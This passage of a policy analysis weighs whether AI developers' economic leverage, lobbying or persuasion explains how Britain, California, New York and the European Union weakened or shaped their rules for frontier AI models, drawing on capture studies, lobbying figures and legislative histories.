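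Competition with China may reverse Block's exception for wartime. The competition gives American officials some of the urgency of a war, but private companies still decide what to build and pay for most of it. Officials who want to win may therefore depend on the companies more than they would in calmer times. The exception would apply again if Washington began to direct AI development itself, and its use of export law against Fable shows that it already has some of the powers it would need.

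## Did leverage change the rules? Britain, California and the European Union

Britain, California and the European Union have each spent years on rules for frontier developers, and each has weakened or dropped some of them. A weakened bill doesn't show whether the minister feared losing a data centre, gave in to a lobbyist, heard a good argument or disliked the stricter version all along. The public record makes some of these explanations more likely than others, but it rarely establishes which is correct.

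### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Why that evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing investment or access | Internal papers mention the loss, or officials change the rule before any company contacts them | Growth is a respectable reason, so officials may cite it when they had another |
| Lobbying | A change follows a company's request and copies its wording | In a long negotiation, almost every change follows some meeting |
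| Persuasion | Independent experts make the same objection to the rule | The experts may depend on industry for money or data |
| Prior agreement | The official held the same view before the company asked | Years of dependence may have shaped the view |
| Pressure from another government | Diplomatic letters, tariff threats, or a change soon after a foreign election | The foreign government may be acting for its companies |

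Timing is the easiest of these to check and to misread. If officials meet companies in four weeks out of five, about four-fifths of all changes will fall in a week with a meeting, even if the meetings have no effect. A change that officials make before any contact with companies is much better evidence that they anticipated the companies' reaction, but it is hard to prove that there was no contact.

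Internal government papers would be the best evidence of whether leverage changed the rules, but many are not public. British freedom of information law lets ministries withhold papers on the formulation of policy, and California exempts the governor's correspondence from disclosure, so researchers rely heavily on what officials say in public or tell journalists anonymously.

### What the existing studies measure

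*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in nine.

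Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. They also named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy has failed the public.

The study wasn't designed to find structural power. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they thought them less relevant to the United States, and no interviewee discussed investment in legislators' districts. Some of what the study counts as agenda-setting may be structural power, though. One expert said that developers claim their economic or political role is too important for the government to interfere with. A legislator who believes this will expect a loss from regulating developers.

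Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from political donations to exaggerated claims about technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from an experts' collection about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms.

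As Birhane and colleagues say, that number doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the count depends heavily on which articles one reads. Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They resolved these differences through discussion, but another pair might have reached different labels. The list also includes breaches of privacy and copyright law, which may be serious but don't necessarily show that a company influenced its regulator.

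One coder marked a partnership between Mistral, a French AI developer, and a German defence company as economic coercion of government. The team then decided that this label should cover only explicit threats and removed it from the article. The rule was sensible for reading news reports, but it excludes officials' unspoken fears from the 249 instances. The closest evidence is that 12 articles justified industry's position by appealing to competitiveness, and in eight of them the coders also found a government adopting the industry's framing.

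In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh build on the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that policy changes when attention to a problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. They argue that large technology companies can influence all three, and they add technology as a fourth factor, which these companies dominate. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they propose the "super policy entrepreneur" as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, of a company that is active at every stage of policymaking.

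Taeihagh told NUS, his university, that the team had expected more clashes between governments and these companies but saw "symbiosis" instead. That finding fits governments already agreeing with the companies at least as well as it fits governments fearing them, because a government that wants AI for its own work may not need persuading to regulate its developers lightly. The theory is useful for suggesting where to look, but it is hard to test because a company that is active everywhere will have been active before almost any outcome.

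### Lobbying as the rival explanation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The main figures in the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

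The older technology companies spend more. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts 2025 lobbying spending on all subjects at $17.89 million for Amazon and $13.10 million for Alphabet. It also cites a *New York Times* report that Meta had set aside $65 million to help elect AI-friendly state officials. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six AI and technology companies in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

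Amazon spends less than 0.01% as much on lobbying as the $220 billion it planned to invest in 2026. But this doesn't show that investment gives it more influence than lobbying does, because a well-timed meeting can be influential and cost almost nothing.

Lobbying spending also doesn't show which side a company is on. Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Over the first three quarters, Anthropic spent about 50% more than OpenAI, yet its chief executive was asking for a federal agency that could block releases. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a filing names the subject a company lobbied on but not its position on each provision, and can't show that any decision changed.

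Some of the spending was probably defensive. PYMNTS lists rules on releasing new models among the industry's main concerns and links that concern to the government's order against Fable. It also quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who says the companies lobby for industrial support as well as against regulation.

Federal filings don't cover what companies spend on lobbying in London, Sacramento or Brussels. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, estimated in 2025 that digital companies spend €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions.

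### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech two weeks later, which set out its plans. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law passed within a year would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding.

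No bill appeared to place the promised requirements on developers, and by spring 2026 the government had not even held a consultation, according to Computer Weekly. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill and instead included a plan to make AI easier to adopt. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the speech proposed "sandboxes", which would let businesses try out AI products under controlled conditions where existing rules slow them down.

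The best evidence for why this happened comes from a *Guardian* report of February 2025, based on unnamed Labour sources. They said ministers had planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over large models for testing by the government's AI institute. One source said a version had existed for months but was now in doubt because of Donald Trump's election, and that ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is close to an anticipated reaction. The proposal also never reached Parliament, and Hacker and Pierson's account suggests structural power should have most of its effect before proposals get that far.

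But according to the sources, ministers worried about both the companies and Trump, who could hurt Britain through tariffs or defence even if every developer stayed. That same month, his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on American technology companies. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

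In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. This is weak evidence that they were rewarding Britain for the missing bill, because they also wanted customers and sites, and were announcing huge projects in many countries at the time.

AI companies wanted Britain to create a copyright exception that would let them train on protected works, and in December 2024 the government said it favoured one that let copyright owners opt out. Musicians and authors campaigned against it, and the exception had not become law by the time of the 2026 King's Speech. Ministers had similar reasons to please AI companies on copyright and on safety, so the companies' failure to get the exception suggests that organised opposition can cancel out those reasons. However, a government that was simply slow would have produced the same two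 results, because delay helped the companies on safety but hurt them on copyright.

The government does seem to have been slow, or at least divided. In June 2025, Kyle put off the short bill in favour of a broader one that would also deal with copyright, and he left the job three months later. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

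Pressure for a law grew in 2026 after AI agents attacked real companies during tests. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes a backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligence and a parliamentary committee's call for an AI bill. The article gives the backbencher's bill little chance of passing without government support. The government rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch" for AI models.

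The companies kept testing voluntary in Britain, although they also had to deal with a capable government institute that wanted to test their models. It is hard to know what they asked for because the government never published a draft law for them to oppose. Birhane and colleagues cite an investigation into technology companies' influence over Labour, so lobbying may have contributed to the delay in legislating. On the available evidence, though, the government's fear of a loss explains the delay better, even if part of what it feared losing was Trump's goodwill rather than the companies' money. It is now possible to separate these two fears. The White House Accord already commits the largest American developers to outside audits, so Trump would have little reason to object to a British law requiring the same audits. If ministers still hesitate over such a law, fear of the American government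 will be a poor explanation.

### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt, in February 2024. The legislature amended it substantially and passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September and signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year later.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
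| Main duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Take "reasonable care" to prevent it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| State body | A new division to oversee frontier models | A smaller board | Incident reports go to the emergency services office |
| Penalties before any harm | Yes | Only if there is an imminent threat to public safety | Yes, for breaking the disclosure rules or the framework |
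| Annual outside audit | Required | Required | Not required |
| Usual maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $500 million in compute, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in SB 53. But SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer's broken promise before anyone is hurt, which the final version of SB 1047 mostly did not.

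Open lobbying explains much of the change between the first two columns, without any need to invoke structural power. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators made changes that included dropping the new division and penalties before harm occurred. The legislators made several of these changes in mid-August, and Wiener's office credited Anthropic by name. In its letter, Anthropic argued chiefly that rigid rules would become outdated because safety practices were still immature, so some legislators may have been persuaded and not just pressured.

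Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024, OpenAI warned in a letter that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters.

Newsom, however, had voiced fears of losing the industry before OpenAI's letter, the best-known warning, arrived. At an AI event in May 2024, three months earlier, he said that over-regulation could put the state in a "perilous position" and that he did not want to cede the industry to other places. Companies had been criticising the bill for months by then, so they may already have influenced him. In his veto message, he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

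In his veto message, Newsom gave a different reason. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for risky purposes, and could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53 uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. The objection applies to both bills, so it can't explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. Their different requirements for developers are a better explanation.

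Other things had changed as well. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report supported transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. In July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. While drafting SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, days before it passed.

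Fear of losing the industry probably contributed to the veto, alongside lobbying by companies and opposition from senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. California still passed a law later. The industry avoided audits, large fines and any bar on releases, but it had to accept enforceable frameworks and incident reports, even though OpenAI wanted California to defer to federal or European arrangements. As in the earlier hypothetical about a softer rule, the governor gave up the parts most likely to drive companies away and kept the less burdensome ones.

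New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the rewritten law of 2026 follows SB 53 closely. It removes the ban on releasing such models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

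Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. It is not home to any of the leading frontier developers, so it had less to lose than California and, according to the theory, should be tougher. But New York isn't home to their headquarters either and accepted a weaker law, and two states are too few to settle whether the theory is right.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union began with no specific duties for general-purpose models and ended up with binding ones:

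| Stage | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing specific to general-purpose models |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register the model, whatever its size |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties |
| AI Act, agreed December 2023 | Document every model, with exemptions for some open-source ones, and test and secure those that pose systemic risk |
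| Code of practice, July 2025 | Use its detailed methods, if they sign it |
| Enforcement, August 2026 | Answer the Commission's requests or risk a fine |

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains most of the increase in 2023. OpenAI briefly talked of leaving Europe, but Parliament still adopted the strictest version on the list. Companies argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which would have shifted most of the work of complying to their customers. Experts also told Wei and colleagues that the industry had pushed for a broad open-source exemption and a higher compute threshold.

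The paper from the three governments was the industry's best chance. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both governments hoped these developers would rival American companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, lobbied for Mistral after joining the company. His access counts as instrumental power, but it probably worked so well because the government already wanted Mistral to succeed. French officials feared losing an industry that barely existed yet, a different fear from the one Lindblom and Block described.

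The final deal gave these companies part of what they wanted. Only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission, must be tested for systemic risk, though that threshold is still ten times lower than California's. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered some members of the European Parliament, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to the large American companies. If French officials had bargained for European independence, they had been too optimistic.

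### Meta and the code of practice

Independent experts spent ten months drafting the code of practice, with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that the code became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. The requirements on deliberate misuse and loss of control remained much stronger, and signatories must generally let outside evaluators test their riskiest models.

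What developers had already agreed to do may explain this pattern better than fear does. Their own frameworks already covered weapons and cyberattacks, so keeping those requirements added little to what they already did, while an assessment of discrimination would have been new. Bloomberg reported that the American government also objected to the code in an April 2025 letter to the Commission.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. In July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. His objection was not obviously a bluff. Meta publishes model weights and can't monitor how they are used, which may have made the code harder for it to follow, and a court might one day have to decide whether the code exceeded the Act.

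Meta's refusal had little visible effect on the rules. The Commission did not reopen the code, and Meta's main competitors signed it. Meta could refuse the voluntary code without losing any customers, but it remained subject to the Act, which applies to any company that sells models in the EU. If the drafters had made their earlier concessions to get every large developer to sign, the concessions did not achieve that.

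### The delay that left developers out

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years, both for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. That November, the Commission proposed a delay after all, but only for the high-risk rules. The delay became law in 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

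The Commission delayed the high-risk rules, which affect banks, manufacturers and employers across Europe, but not the duties that fall on frontier developers. If it had mainly feared losing those developers, we would expect it to have delayed their duties instead. The technical standards needed for the high-risk rules were also late. Ordinary business lobbying and this practical problem therefore explain the delay better than developers' leverage does.

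This comparison has weaknesses. The duties on general-purpose models already applied from August 2025, so delaying them would have been more awkward. Most large developers had signed the code and may not have cared much about a pause. These developers also gain from the high-risk delay when their customers use AI for recruitment or lending. In August 2025, Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, so the Commission may have wanted to offer him something.

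Developers of general-purpose models lost the argument about whether the EU should regulate them at all, but gained a narrower scope and a code that suited most of them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The size of the European market helps explain why the companies accepted these terms. British ministers had a smaller market to bargain with and, unlike the EU, had no existing bill to amend when ChatGPT appeared.

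Leverage may matter more now that the Commission has to enforce the Act. The Commission can reduce the burden on a developer without changing the law, by asking fewer questions or settling a case quietly. In 2024, one expert told Wei and colleagues that authorities, lacking the knowledge and staff to apply older rules, had let technology companies break them for as long as ten years. If the AI Office also lets violations pass, a shortage of staff will be as likely an explanation as developers' leverage.

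### Rules that companies supported

Anthropic backed SB 53, and most of the large American developers signed the European code. Wei and colleagues heard several explanations for such support. Some companies may sincerely want to protect the public. Others may see a political advantage in supporting a rule when a competitor is behaving badly, or may want the law to require what they already do. POGO notes that companies' positions on regulation vary.

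To illustrate the last motive, suppose a developer already spends $20 million a year on safety tests. A law requiring those tests adds nothing to its costs, but a rival that has skipped them must spend $20 million. Raising a rival's costs is different from shutting out new competitors, which was Stigler's classic concern. One expert told Wei and colleagues that such barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

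A rule that only copies current practice can still be useful, because it stops a company from abandoning its tests when money is short. Support is more impressive when the rule would burden the supporter. In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, even though the bill would have exposed the company to audits and penalties of up to 10% of its training costs. Anthropic had obtained concessions first, but it could have joined its rivals in opposing the bill.

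Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so public support alone doesn't reliably show a company's position.

An endorsement can give a developer leverage. A governor can sign a safety law without seeming hostile to the industry much more easily if a leading developer supports it, and he can lose that support by making the law stricter. Anthropic made this exchange explicit when it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. If legislators had guessed what Anthropic wanted and made the same changes before it wrote, researchers would have had no letter to find.
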